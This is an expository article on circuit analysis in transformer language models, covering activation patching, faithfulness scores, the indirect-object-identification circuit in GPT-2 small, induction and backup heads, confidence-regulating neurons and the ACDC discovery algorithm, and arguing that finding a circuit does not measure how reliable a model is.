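# Circuit analysis of transformers: what identifying components explains, and what it leaves unmeasured about coherence and reliability

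## What a circuit is, and the claim that finding one does not measure reliability

Circuit analysis means working out which internal parts of a neural network produce a particular behaviour, and how. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow. Most of the work concerns transformers, the architecture behind GPT, Claude, Llama and most other large language models. Typically, researchers identify a small set of parts and show that the model can still do some narrow task when they switch off everything else. Whether this is evidence that the model does the task dependably depends on what a circuit is and what the usual tests of one measure.

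### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It first converts each input token into a vector, or list of numbers, called an embedding. Each token position then carries a running vector, called the residual stream, through the layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, in which each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in. An early layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, so different layers can use different parts without interfering with each other.

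Two kinds of layer do the adding. An attention layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel and carry information from one token position to another. Each head computes how much attention to give each position up to the current one, and what to copy from the positions it attends to. Elhage and colleagues showed that separate sets of weights govern these two computations, so a researcher can study where a head attends separately from what it copies.

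An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, also called a feed-forward layer, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result to the stream. The numbers between the two matrices are the layer's neurons. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common interpretation of the layer as a kind of memory, in which each neuron responds to some pattern in the stream and adds its own fixed vector when the pattern is present.

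After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Each layer adds its output to the vector, so, ignoring a rescaling step, a token's logit is the sum of direct contributions from the original embedding, each head and each MLP layer. This is why it makes sense to ask how much one part contributed.

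Much of the circuit literature uses GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, 144 heads in all.

### Circuits, ablation and patching

A transformer's computational graph has attention heads and MLP layers as nodes, with an edge wherever the output of one feeds the input of another. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in the graph for GPT-2 small. A circuit is a subgraph, made up of components and connections that someone claims carry out a particular behaviour. Hanna and colleagues add that it should be the smallest subgraph that does so, but *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) notes that researchers typically don't claim to have found the smallest.

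*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) provides the standard example. It studies indirect object identification (IOI), a task built on sentences that introduce two people and then name one of them again as the giver of something. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". GPT-2 small prefers the right name to the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for this task.

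To claim that a component matters, a researcher has to interfere with it. Ablation does this by replacing the component's output with something uninformative and measuring how much the model's performance drops. Zeros are the simplest replacement, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may depend on the component's average output. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, so they used the average output over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. This preserved the sentence structure while removing the information about which name was repeated.

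Activation patching is more targeted, because the replacement value comes from a particular other prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model:

1. Run the clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store the output of every component.
2. Run a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record the answer.
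3. Run the corrupted prompt again, with one component's output overwritten by its stored value from the clean run.

If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris" in the third run, the component helps to carry the information about which landmark the sentence mentions. The usual measure of the movement is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". It equals the logarithm of the odds the model gives one answer over the other. Some invented numbers show the arithmetic:

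| Run | Logit of "Paris" | Logit of "Rome" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Corrupted | 5 | 9 | −4 |
| Corrupted, one head patched | 8 | 6 | 2 |

The odds are about 55 to 1 in favour of Paris in the clean run and about 55 to 1 against it in the corrupted run. Patching the head moves the logit difference from −4 to 2, which is 6 of the 8 points that separate the two runs, so the normalised patching effect is 0.75. A head that moved the difference only to −3.6 would score 0.05, and most researchers would leave it out of the circuit.

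The components this procedure finds depend on the pair of prompts. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, one prompt is an English sentence about the Colosseum. Patching from the same sentence in Italian locates components that carry the language of the prompt, while patching from a sentence about the Louvre locates components that deal with the landmark. The procedure misses any component that behaves identically on both prompts, however much the model depends on it.

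The direction of the patch also matters. Restoring a clean value in a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while inserting a corrupted value into a clean run tests whether the component is necessary. If either of two heads can do a job alone, corrupting one changes nothing, and a researcher who ran only that test on single heads would miss both. Heimersheim and Nanda also stress that a patching result applies to the distribution of prompts in the experiment and does not establish how the model behaves elsewhere. This limits what a circuit can show about reliability, by which this literature's critics mean how often the output is correct over a stated set of inputs.

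### Faithfulness

Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they turn the method round: they leave the circuit alone and patch everything outside it. In the version that Hanna and colleagues use, the model runs on the clean prompt while every edge outside the circuit carries its value from the corrupted prompt. A circuit that contained all the edges would simply be the clean run, and a circuit with no edges would be the corrupted run. Those two cases fix the ends of a scale:

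**faithfulness = (circuit − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)**

Each term is the model's average score on the task, such as the average logit difference, under the condition named. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit alone scores as well as the whole model, and 0 means it scores no better than the model does on corrupted prompts. With the invented numbers above, a circuit with a logit difference of 3.2 would have a faithfulness of 7.2 / 8, or 0.9. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that had 1 to 2% of the edges and a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

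Faithfulness scores have no fixed upper limit. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit with a faithfulness of 3.48, which means the circuit far outscored the full model. This can happen when a circuit leaves out components that suppress the answer. *Query Circuits* (2025) therefore uses a score that stays between 0 and 1 and penalises overshooting as much as falling short. Other researchers compare the full probability distributions of the circuit and the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) shows that scores also change with the choice of ablation.

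All of these variants compare the circuit with the model and don't test whether the model's answer is true. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) reports each circuit's faithfulness to the model separately from its accuracy against the correct answers. If the model gives a wrong answer, a circuit that describes it well should give the same wrong answer.

### Four questions about a circuit

Discussions of circuits easily run together questions that need different experiments.

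- Which parts do the work? Ablation and patching address this.
- Does the proposed circuit reproduce the model? Faithfulness scores address this.
- Would the same circuit turn up again if someone repeated the search with other data, another random seed or other settings? Only repeated searches can show it.
- Is the computation going right on this input?

Only the question about the present input concerns whether the computation is working properly. Localising the parts, measuring their faithfulness and repeating the search provide information about a circuit and a set of test prompts. Those results do not change with the next prompt. Because a model can get one sentence right and the next one wrong, a check on whether the computation is working properly would have to produce a new result for each input.

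### The argument

Anatoly Krasnovsky of Innopolis University in Russia makes explicit the claim that finding a circuit does not measure reliability. In *Measuring Uncertainty in Transformer Circuits with Effective Information Consistency* (2025), he asks of an already identified circuit, "is it functioning coherently on this input?" He observes that the same model may answer a factual prompt correctly or hallucinate, producing a plausible falsehood, and he proposes a score for the coherence of an active circuit. The argument that such a score is needed has three premises.

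1. A circuit is a claim about structure. It says that certain components, connected in a certain way, carry out a behaviour on a certain kind of prompt.
2. The same structure can run when the model is right and when the model is wrong.
3. An error rate requires a count of right and wrong answers, and a warning requires some quantity that differs between the right cases and the wrong ones.

It follows that naming the circuit supplies neither an error rate nor a warning.

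The first premise is a definition, and the third is close to one. The second is a factual claim with reasonable but thin evidence. In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger. The model answered correctly when the prompt had a plain format and wrongly when it had a question-and-answer format. Sandoval broke the model's internal activity into features, which are directions that each respond to one recognisable thing. He found that the correct and incorrect runs shared 40 to 60% of these features, with an overlap of 80% at the tenth layer. He concluded that the formats reconfigure shared components and that there is no separate circuit for the error.

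This single case warrants caution. Sandoval ran each format 1,000 times at temperature zero, where a model should give nearly the same output every time, so the thousand trials provide little more evidence than one. Two of the five pairs of decimals he tried showed the error, and his repair worked on one of those two.

Better evidence comes from the IOI circuit. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) traced some of GPT-2 small's mistakes on the task. In one, the model answered "Courtney" instead of "Sara", partly because components outside the circuit published by Wang and colleagues altered the signals that steer the circuit's name-copying heads. Those heads were active in producing the wrong answer, so a researcher who checked only that the circuit was present and active would not have detected a problem.

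The second premise need only be a claim about what is possible. A circuit cannot do exactly the same thing in both cases, because if the final answers differ on two prompts, some internal values must differ too.

### A circuit that agrees with its model 99 times in 100

Suppose a circuit gives the same answer as its model on 99 of 100 prompts, which most researchers would count as an excellent match. Suppose the model answers 80 of the 100 correctly. The circuit then answers 79 correctly if only the model is right on the prompt where they disagree, 81 if only the circuit is right, and 80 if both are wrong.

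Now suppose the model is right on only 40 of the 100 prompts. By the same reasoning, the circuit is right on 39 to 41. Agreement is 99% in both cases, but the model's error rate is 20% in the first and 60% in the second. In general, the circuit's accuracy can differ from the model's by at most the share of prompts on which they disagree. High agreement therefore means that the two accuracies are close, but it doesn't determine whether they are high or low. Measuring the model's error rate requires checking its answers, which can be done without the circuit.

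The example favors circuits in one respect, because it leaves out where the disagreements fall. Zhang and colleagues split the prompts into those the model gets right and those it gets wrong, and measured agreement on each group. For IOI on GPT-2 small, with everything outside the circuit replaced by averages, the hand-made circuit and three found by automated methods matched the model on 97.3 to 99.5% of the prompts it answered correctly. On the prompts it got wrong, they matched its answer only 11.4 to 41.7% of the time. The hand-made circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 but reproduced 15.2% of the model's errors.

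Average agreement can be high despite this because the model's errors are rare. At the 0.7% error rate that Wang and colleagues measured, the hand-made circuit would agree with the model on about 98.9% of all prompts, almost exactly the figure in the invented example. A rule that always picked the right name would agree on 99.3% and reproduce none of the errors. A near-perfect agreement score on this task therefore doesn't show that we know anything about how the model fails.

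The rarity of errors does not fully explain why a circuit preserves right answers better than wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues extracted one circuit using a set of multiple-choice science questions, 38.4% of which Gemma-2, a small open model from Google, got wrong. With 1% of the edges, that circuit preserved 80.3% of the model's right choices on test questions and 54.4% of its wrong ones. Some of the gap reflects close calls, since a model's errors may cluster where its top two answers have similar scores and a small disturbance can flip the choice. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers with similar margins, several of the gaps on science questions shrank, but the gaps on IOI remained.

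### What knowledge of the mechanism might still provide

A defender of circuit analysis can accept that naming a circuit does not measure reliability and reply that someone who knows the mechanism may still be able to build such a measure. If a right answer depends on one group of heads suppressing the repeated name, anyone with access to the model can compute how strong that suppression is on a given prompt, and it may be lower when the model is about to fail. Knowing the mechanism might also help a mathematician prove that the model must be right on at least a certain share of a defined set of inputs.

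The definition of "circuit" doesn't settle either possibility. Experiments would have to show whether an internal number separates errors from correct answers, and the baseline is demanding because the model's output probabilities already give a rough sign of doubt. Whether a proof yields a bound high enough to be useful is a mathematical question. Krasnovsky hypothesizes that a circuit's parts fit together less well during a hallucination, but he deferred the tests on language models.

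Some evidence supports the defender. Zhang and colleagues searched for the components missing from the IOI circuit and added 63 heads at specified token positions. On fresh prompts, the share of errors reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points. A deliberate search could therefore find the causes of many errors that the original circuit missed.

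Wang and colleagues had earlier used their circuit to predict where the model would make mistakes. The circuit detects which name appears twice, so they wrote passages in which both names do. In one, John and Mary go to a store, an extra sentence says that Mary had a good day, and then John gives a bottle of milk to someone the model has to name. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of these cases, compared with 0.7% without the extra sentence. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. The circuit helped them predict more errors on this type of passage, but not which individual passages the model would get wrong. Wang and colleagues also conceded that someone could have found such simple examples without the circuit, and that they did not fully understand what the model was doing on them.

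## Case studies by hand: the components researchers have named

Wang and colleagues could write sentences that cause GPT-2 small to make mistakes because they knew what the heads in their circuit do. Researchers work out such roles mostly by hand. They ablate or patch one component, look at where it attends, and test their guess about its function on new text. The resulting descriptions are the most detailed accounts of how transformers do anything, so they are a good test of how much knowing a model's components helps a person judge whether its answer will be right.

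### Induction heads

The best-known of these mechanisms is the induction head, which predicts B after a sequence of the form A B ... A. For example, if a text mentions "Ada Byron" and later "Ada", the induction head predicts "Byron" as the next word. Elhage and colleagues first found induction heads in small attention-only models. Olsson and colleagues (2022) then linked them to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt.

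Following the mechanism requires a little more detail about attention. A head turns the vector at the current position into a query, and it turns the vector at each position up to that one into a key and a value. It attends most to the positions whose keys match the query, and it copies their values. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, divide the induction circuit into five steps:

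1. At B, a head in an early layer attends one position back, to A.
2. That head, called a previous-token head, copies A's identity into the residual stream at B. The stream there now records both that this token is B and that A came before it.
3. When A appears again, an induction head in a later layer forms its query from the current token. It forms its keys from what the previous-token head wrote, and its values from the tokens themselves.
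4. The key at B matches the query, because both encode A, so the induction head attends to B.
5. The induction head copies B to the current position, which raises B's logit.

Singh and colleagues studied why this circuit tends to appear suddenly during training. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences that paired images of characters with labels and then showed one of the characters again. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so the model had to look up the answer in its prompt. For a long stretch of training, it guessed between the two labels in the prompt and was right half the time. Then its accuracy rose abruptly to 99.99%.

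To explain the jump, they fixed some of the five steps in their finished form throughout training and let the model learn the rest. A model that only had to learn the copying improved smoothly. They concluded that the jump probably comes from three subcircuits that must form together: one records the previous token, one matches the query to the key, and one copies the label. Training on more kinds of character delayed the matching subcircuit, and training on more labels delayed the copying one.

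They also found more induction heads than the task needs, a redundancy that tests on single heads miss. When they removed the strongest of the eight heads in the second layer, accuracy fell by about one percentage point. When they kept that head and removed the other seven, accuracy was again about 98%.

Induction heads also appear in larger models. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) reports a group of three to six in every model tested, the largest of which has 7 billion parameters. Removing the group did much more damage than removing random heads from the same layers, so Xu calls it causally necessary. But the three largest models apparently seldom made the right prediction even with the group intact. On sequences of random tokens with a single repeated A, their baseline scores were 4.05%, 1.00% and 4.80%, which seem to be the shares of sequences on which the model's top prediction was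 B.

### The indirect object identification circuit

The IOI circuit contains induction heads but uses them for a different purpose. For a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", Wang and colleagues describe the computation as three steps: find the names, discard any name that appears twice, and output the remaining name. They sorted the circuit's 26 heads into seven classes.

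At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Induction heads produce the same result by attending to "went", which previous-token heads have already marked as following "John". In ordinary repeated text, this would raise the logit of "went". Here, later heads use the output as a sign that "John" is a repeat and as a pointer to where the name first appeared. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the model converts the induction heads' output into this signal.

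The remaining steps take place at the last word, "to". Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) attend from "to" to the second "John" and write the information about the repeat into the queries of later heads, which makes those heads attend less to both occurrences of "John". Three name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two negative name movers attend to the names too, but lower the logit of whichever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads limit the model's loss on sentences it gets wrong by making its predictions less confident. The final class consists of eight backup name movers, which do not normally copy the answer.

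To find these heads, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching, a refinement of activation patching. Ordinary patching of a head changes everything downstream of it, whereas path patching changes only the head's effect on a chosen receiver, along paths that bypass other attention heads. With the logits as the receiver, patching three heads sharply lowered the logit difference between the two names, and patching two others raised it. The three that lowered it were the name movers, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, numbered by layer and then head. When the researchers simulated perfect attention to a name, these heads put that name among the five most likely outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

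Next, Wang and colleagues used the name movers' queries as the receiver and found the S-inhibition heads. They then used the S-inhibition heads' values as the receiver and found the duplicate-token and induction heads. An S-inhibition head could pass on either which name to avoid or which position to avoid. They inverted one signal at a time and showed that both matter, but that the position matters more.

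All this evidence depends on the test sentences. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) used only the weights, and measured how much the directions one head writes to overlap with the directions a later head reads from. They found strong links from S-inhibition head 8.10 to the queries of a name mover and two backups, and from previous-token heads to the keys of induction heads. This supports Wang and colleagues' account, although there were almost no connections between named heads through values. Yamagiwa and colleagues also replaced one of the duplicate-token heads with another that scored higher, and labelled additional previous-token and induction heads, so which heads get a name depends partly on the researcher's cut-off.

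The circuit also leaves out the MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues did not try to explain. Removing any one MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of those layers together left the model unable to do the task.

### Completeness and minimality

The circuit did well on faithfulness. Its average logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so it retained 87% of the model's performance. Wang and colleagues added two tests because a faithful circuit can leave out half of the mechanism. If a model contains two identical copies of a circuit and answers correctly when either works, one copy alone is perfectly faithful even though it omits the other.

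Completeness tests for this by damaging the circuit and the model in the same way. Write F for the average logit difference, C for the circuit, M for the model, and K for any subset of the circuit's components. A circuit is complete if, for every K,

**|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| is small.**

In the example with two copies, suppose K is the entire copy that the researcher found. Removing K leaves nothing in the circuit, but the model still answers correctly using the other copy, so the gap is large.

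Minimality tests for components that do nothing. A component v passes if there is some subset K such that removing v as well as K changes the score noticeably:

**|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)| is large.**

The test allows K to vary because redundancy can hide a component's effect. If another component in the circuit duplicates v, removing v changes nothing until the duplicate is also removed.

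Every head in the IOI circuit passed the minimality test, although some changed the logit difference by little more than 1% of its original value. Completeness was harder to establish. The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could only test a sample. Random subsets and whole classes of heads produced small gaps, but a search for large gaps found subsets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. These subsets usually mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

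Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit without the backup or negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's, so judging by faithfulness alone would have meant choosing the wrong circuit. The smaller circuit failed the completeness test, even on random subsets and whole classes of heads.

All three tests rely on the logit difference between two names, which is a narrow standard of correctness. GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of the sentences, but gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) applied a stricter standard to 300 IOI prompts, counting an answer as correct only if the first word the model generated was the right name. GPT-2 small scored 79.7%, which they describe as in line with the original result,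 although the two figures are based on different standards.

Most of the failures occurred when the object was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of those 45 prompts, compared with 19 of the other 255. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated new prompts with other random seeds, failure rates on the sentences about keys were still between 75% and 93%. A plausible reason is that "the" is a likely next word after "gave the keys to", as in "the keys to the house". The strict standard counts "the" as an error, while the logit difference ignores it. The model could therefore fail on these prompts even if the name-copying circuit works exactly as Wang and colleagues describe.

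### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers when they switched off all three name movers to check whether they had missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had begun to copy the right name to the output. They classed the eight with the largest direct effect as backups. Before the intervention, four of these heads had resembled name movers, two had copied both names equally, one had favoured the first "John", and one had seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

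Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair, and because of it an accurate list of parts can lead to badly wrong predictions about damage. The model still favoured the right name almost as strongly after the three name movers stopped working, but a reader who knew from the list that these heads write the answer would have expected it to fail. An alarm built on the list would have gone off for the same reason. To find out how the model behaves when a part fails, researchers have to remove the part and test the model.

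It isn't clear why models develop backups. Wang and colleagues suggest dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and so favors models that still work without them. Dropout can't account for all redundancy, since Singh and colleagues found spare induction heads in models they trained without it. It is also unclear how much self-repair helps with ordinary mistakes, since the name movers may be fully active when these occur, as they were when the model answered "Courtney".

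### Copy suppression, successor heads and the Greater-Than task

McDougall and colleagues (2023) later classed the negative name movers as an example of a more general behavior called copy suppression. A copy-suppression head attends to an earlier word that the model is already likely to output again and lowers that word's logit. In GPT-2 small this hurts performance on IOI, because the likely word is the right name. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) found that copy suppression instead helps on this task in Pythia, a family of open models. In Pythia, both names are already likely when the signal reaches these heads, and the heads suppress the name that appears more often, which is the wrong one.

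Gould and colleagues (2023) described successor heads, which take an item in an ordered sequence, such as "11" or "Thursday", and raise the logit of the next one, "12" or "Friday". These heads contribute to the Greater-Than task, in which the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Any ending from 33 to 99 makes sense. Researchers score the model by subtracting the total probability of the invalid endings from that of the valid ones.

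MLP layers contribute much of the model's performance on the Greater-Than task. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) found that the last few MLP layers of GPT-2 small raise the probability of years later than the starting year. Researchers know much less about these layers than about the heads. Tigges and colleagues tracked only attention heads because nobody has a good account of what these MLP layers do in other contexts.

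### Neurons that set the model's confidence

The components described so far mostly affect which token the model ranks as most likely. A small group of neurons in the last MLP layer affects how high that token's probability is, so they seem more relevant to reliability than the other named components. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the main account of these neurons.

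Researchers measure confidence by the entropy of the output, which is −Σ p log p, summed over every token in the vocabulary, where p is the token's probability. Entropy is near zero when one token has almost all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. Neurons that change this entropy are called entropy neurons. They looked odd to the researchers who first noticed them because they have unusually large output weights but almost no direct effect on any token's logit.

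Entropy neurons work through LayerNorm, the rescaling step just before the final matrix. LayerNorm divides the vector by the standard deviation of its entries, so anything that makes the vector longer shrinks every other contribution to it. Stolfo and colleagues showed that the final matrix in GPT-2 small almost ignores about a dozen of the vector's 768 dimensions. Entropy neurons write almost exclusively in those directions. This lengthens the vector without favouring any token, so LayerNorm divides by a larger number and all the logits shrink together.

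Some invented numbers for a vocabulary of three tokens show the effect of doubling the divisor:

| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 4 | 86.7% | 2 | 66.5% |
| "John" | 2 | 11.7% | 1 | 24.5% |
| "the" | 0 | 1.6% | 0 | 9.0% |

The ranking stays the same while the entropy rises from 0.44 to 0.83, using natural logarithms.

To test the explanation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average value on 25,600 tokens of web text, once with the divisor free to change and once with it frozen. Freezing the divisor removed a substantial part of the effect for six entropy neurons, and in some cases most of it, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. The usual method, adding up each component's direct contribution to the logits, would not have revealed this. They found such neurons in models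 from five families, including a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters.

They also identified token-frequency neurons, which regulate confidence differently, by pushing the model's output towards or away from the frequencies of tokens in its training text. The output moves closer to those frequencies when the model is unsure. One such neuron in a Pythia model lowers confidence by suppressing common tokens. This works because the model predicts common tokens even more often than their frequency warrants.

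The most detailed example is a GPT-2 small neuron labelled 11.2378. It slightly increases the model's loss when the top prediction is correct, but prevents a very large loss when the model is confidently wrong. In one web text, the model confidently but wrongly continued "Mes" with "otherapy", and the neuron became active and reduced the loss. The neuron matters most in repeated text, where induction heads make the model very confident. Stolfo and colleagues fed the model passages of 100 tokens, each repeated once. When they capped the neuron during the repeat at its average level from the first reading, the output's entropy fell by up to 70%. Disabling three induction heads reduced the neuron's activity almost to its level before the repeat, so the induction heads appear to drive it.

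This is good evidence that models contain machinery for adjusting confidence, but it doesn't show that the adjustment is correct. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so about 87% of the predictions it makes with 87% probability are correct. In the invented table, either set of probabilities might be the calibrated one. If "Mary" is the right answer in 87 of 100 such cases, the neuron has made the model too cautious, and if it is right in 67 of them, the neuron has corrected the model's overconfidence. We can only tell which is true by counting right answers. The neuron also leaves the ranking almost unchanged, so it has little effect on how often the top answer is wrong.

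*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) defines calibration error as the difference between a model's entropy and its log loss. Researchers can compute entropy from the model's output alone, but they need real text to compute log loss, because it depends on the probability the model gave to the words that actually came next. The paper cites an earlier finding that a model's entropy matches its log loss at the start of a generated passage and then rises as the passage gets longer. The model has the same entropy neurons at every step, so a researcher could not have predicted this rise just from knowing that those neurons exist.

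Studies of further training suggest the same thing. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared entropy neurons in base models and in versions after later stages of training, and found them nearly identical. Yet later training can change calibration considerably. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can make a model overconfident, typically more so as its entropy collapses. Together, these findings make it likely that calibration can change while the neurons stay the same, but they don't prove it, because they come from separate studies of different kinds of training. The reinforcement-learning study also found that the correlation between entropy and performance depends heavily on the task and the performance measure, so low entropy is not a dependable sign of a right answer.

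The name "entropy neurons" may be too narrow. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) studied prompts that contradict what a model learned in training. In models of up to 8 billion parameters, ablating entropy neurons significantly shifted whether the model relied on the prompt or on its training. Neurons that supposedly adjust only confidence can therefore help determine the answer in such conflicts.

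### What happens to the parts when the model changes

Developers often continue training a model after researchers have studied it, so the named components may not stay where they were. Tigges and colleagues followed Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through training on 300 billion tokens, using an automated method to find the circuits for four simple tasks at many points. Induction heads appeared in most of the models soon after 2 billion tokens. Name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, around the time the models learned the IOI task.

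Individual heads did not always keep their roles. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion training tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The main successor head lost its function late in training, just as another head was taking it on. The models' average performance on the tasks changed little.

Tigges and colleagues tested whether the procedure had changed along with the heads by working out the final IOI circuit and measuring how important its main connections were earlier in training. For example, they measured the share of the influence on the name movers that came from S-inhibition heads. The shares were generally above 50% and did not shift dramatically when heads swapped roles. The larger models used the same broad procedure, although the 160-million-parameter model did not use duplicate-token heads. The evidence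 covers simple tasks in a single model family, and Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks may allow a wider range of solutions.

The heads that perform a task can also differ between training runs. Xu trained a model with 51 million parameters six times from different random starting points. All six versions learned to retrieve a code word from earlier in the prompt, but each used different heads. A description of the procedure is therefore more likely than a list of head numbers to apply to another version of a model.

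Fine-tuning, or further training on narrower data, can do the reverse and change the behaviour while the parts remain recognisable. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small on IOI sentences. The average logit difference rose to 6.32 after one pass through the data and to 26.83 after 100. The original heads had the same functions but stronger effects, and new heads developed those functions too. One backup, head 10.10, became a regular name mover, and its direct contribution to the logit difference rose from 0.4 to 1.8. The negative name movers also grew stronger, although they reduce the logit difference. GPT-2 small almost always preferred the right name before fine-tuning, so the larger logit difference must mostly reflect greater confidence rather than more correct answers.

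Chhabra and colleagues then fine-tuned the original model on bad data. In one version, they replaced the correct final name with a random one that did not appear in the sentence. After three passes, the model's most likely continuation of "After John and Mary went to the store, John gave milk to" was still "Mary", with a logit of 21.70. The next four were "Elizabeth", "Melissa", "Christine" and "Stephanie", with logits from 21.40 down to 21.08. Even if these five names were the only possible continuations, "Mary" would have a probability of only about 28%.

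The damage was mainly in the existing circuit, where the name movers had lost their ability to copy the right name. The model had not acquired a new mechanism for avoiding that name. A second set of bad data, which taught the model to repeat the subject's name, also did its damage through the existing heads, while a third had no noticeable effect. When Chhabra and colleagues retrained the corrupted models on correct sentences, the original mechanisms returned after a few passes through the data.

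## Automated search for circuits

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by patching one group of heads at a time and deciding after each experiment where to look next. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) divides this kind of work into three steps. A researcher chooses a behaviour, with prompts that produce it and a metric for it, decides how finely to divide the model into parts, and then patches until only the necessary connections remain. The paper automates the patching, but a person still has to make the earlier choices and work out what the remaining parts do.

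Automated search also requires researchers to write a formula for what makes one circuit better than another. The formula makes it easy to check whether the correctness of the model's answers affects the search.

### A graph with 32,491 edges

The graph that most of these methods use for GPT-2 small has 158 nodes: the input, 144 attention heads, 12 MLP layers and the output. Each head has three sets of incoming edges, because its queries, keys and values each read the residual stream. A head in the sixth layer, for example, can read from the input and from the 13 components in each of the five earlier layers, so it has 66 sources and 198 incoming edges. The edges into all the heads, the MLP layers and the output total 32,491, the number Hanna and colleagues counted.

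A circuit either includes or excludes each edge, so there are 2^32,491 possible circuits, a number with 9,781 digits. Restricting the search to whole heads still leaves 2^144 combinations, or about 2 × 10^43. Nobody can test every circuit, so every practical method either judges edges one at a time or estimates the importance of all edges at once.

These methods usually cut an edge by replacing its value with the one it has on a corrupted prompt, as the faithfulness test does. The sending component's other edges still carry its normal output, so the search can show that a head matters to one later component but not to another.

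### ACDC: cutting one edge at a time

Conmy and colleagues called their main algorithm Automatic Circuit DisCovery, or ACDC. It compares the circuit's output with the model's using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

**KL = Σ P(t) log [P(t) / Q(t)]**

summed over every token t in the vocabulary. P(t) is the full model's probability for the token and Q(t) is the circuit's. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The algorithm works as follows:

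1. Start with the whole graph and choose a threshold, τ.
2. Go through the nodes in order, from the output back to the input.
3. At each node, cut one incoming edge and run what is left of the graph on the prompts.
4. If the average KL divergence rises by less than τ, leave the edge cut. Otherwise restore it.
5. After testing every edge into every node, return the edges that remain.

Suppose the threshold τ is 0.01 and the divergence is currently 0.200. If cutting an edge raises the divergence to 0.204, the search removes the edge. If cutting the next one raises it from 0.204 to 0.230, the search keeps that edge. Each comparison starts from the current subgraph, so small increases can accumulate. A hundred cuts that each add 0.004 would raise the divergence by 0.4, although each increase is less than half the threshold.

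On the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which an earlier manual study had found. These edges covered all five component types that the study had described.

The circuit ACDC finds depends on the threshold, the metric, the corrupted prompts, how finely the researcher divides the model, and the order in which the algorithm tests the edges into a node. Conmy and colleagues found that the order changed the outcome in one of their experiments. This can happen when either of two edges can carry the same information, because ACDC can cut the one it tests first and must then keep the other. The replacement value mattered more. On two tiny transformers built to run known programs, the algorithm recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly when it replaced them with corrupted activations.

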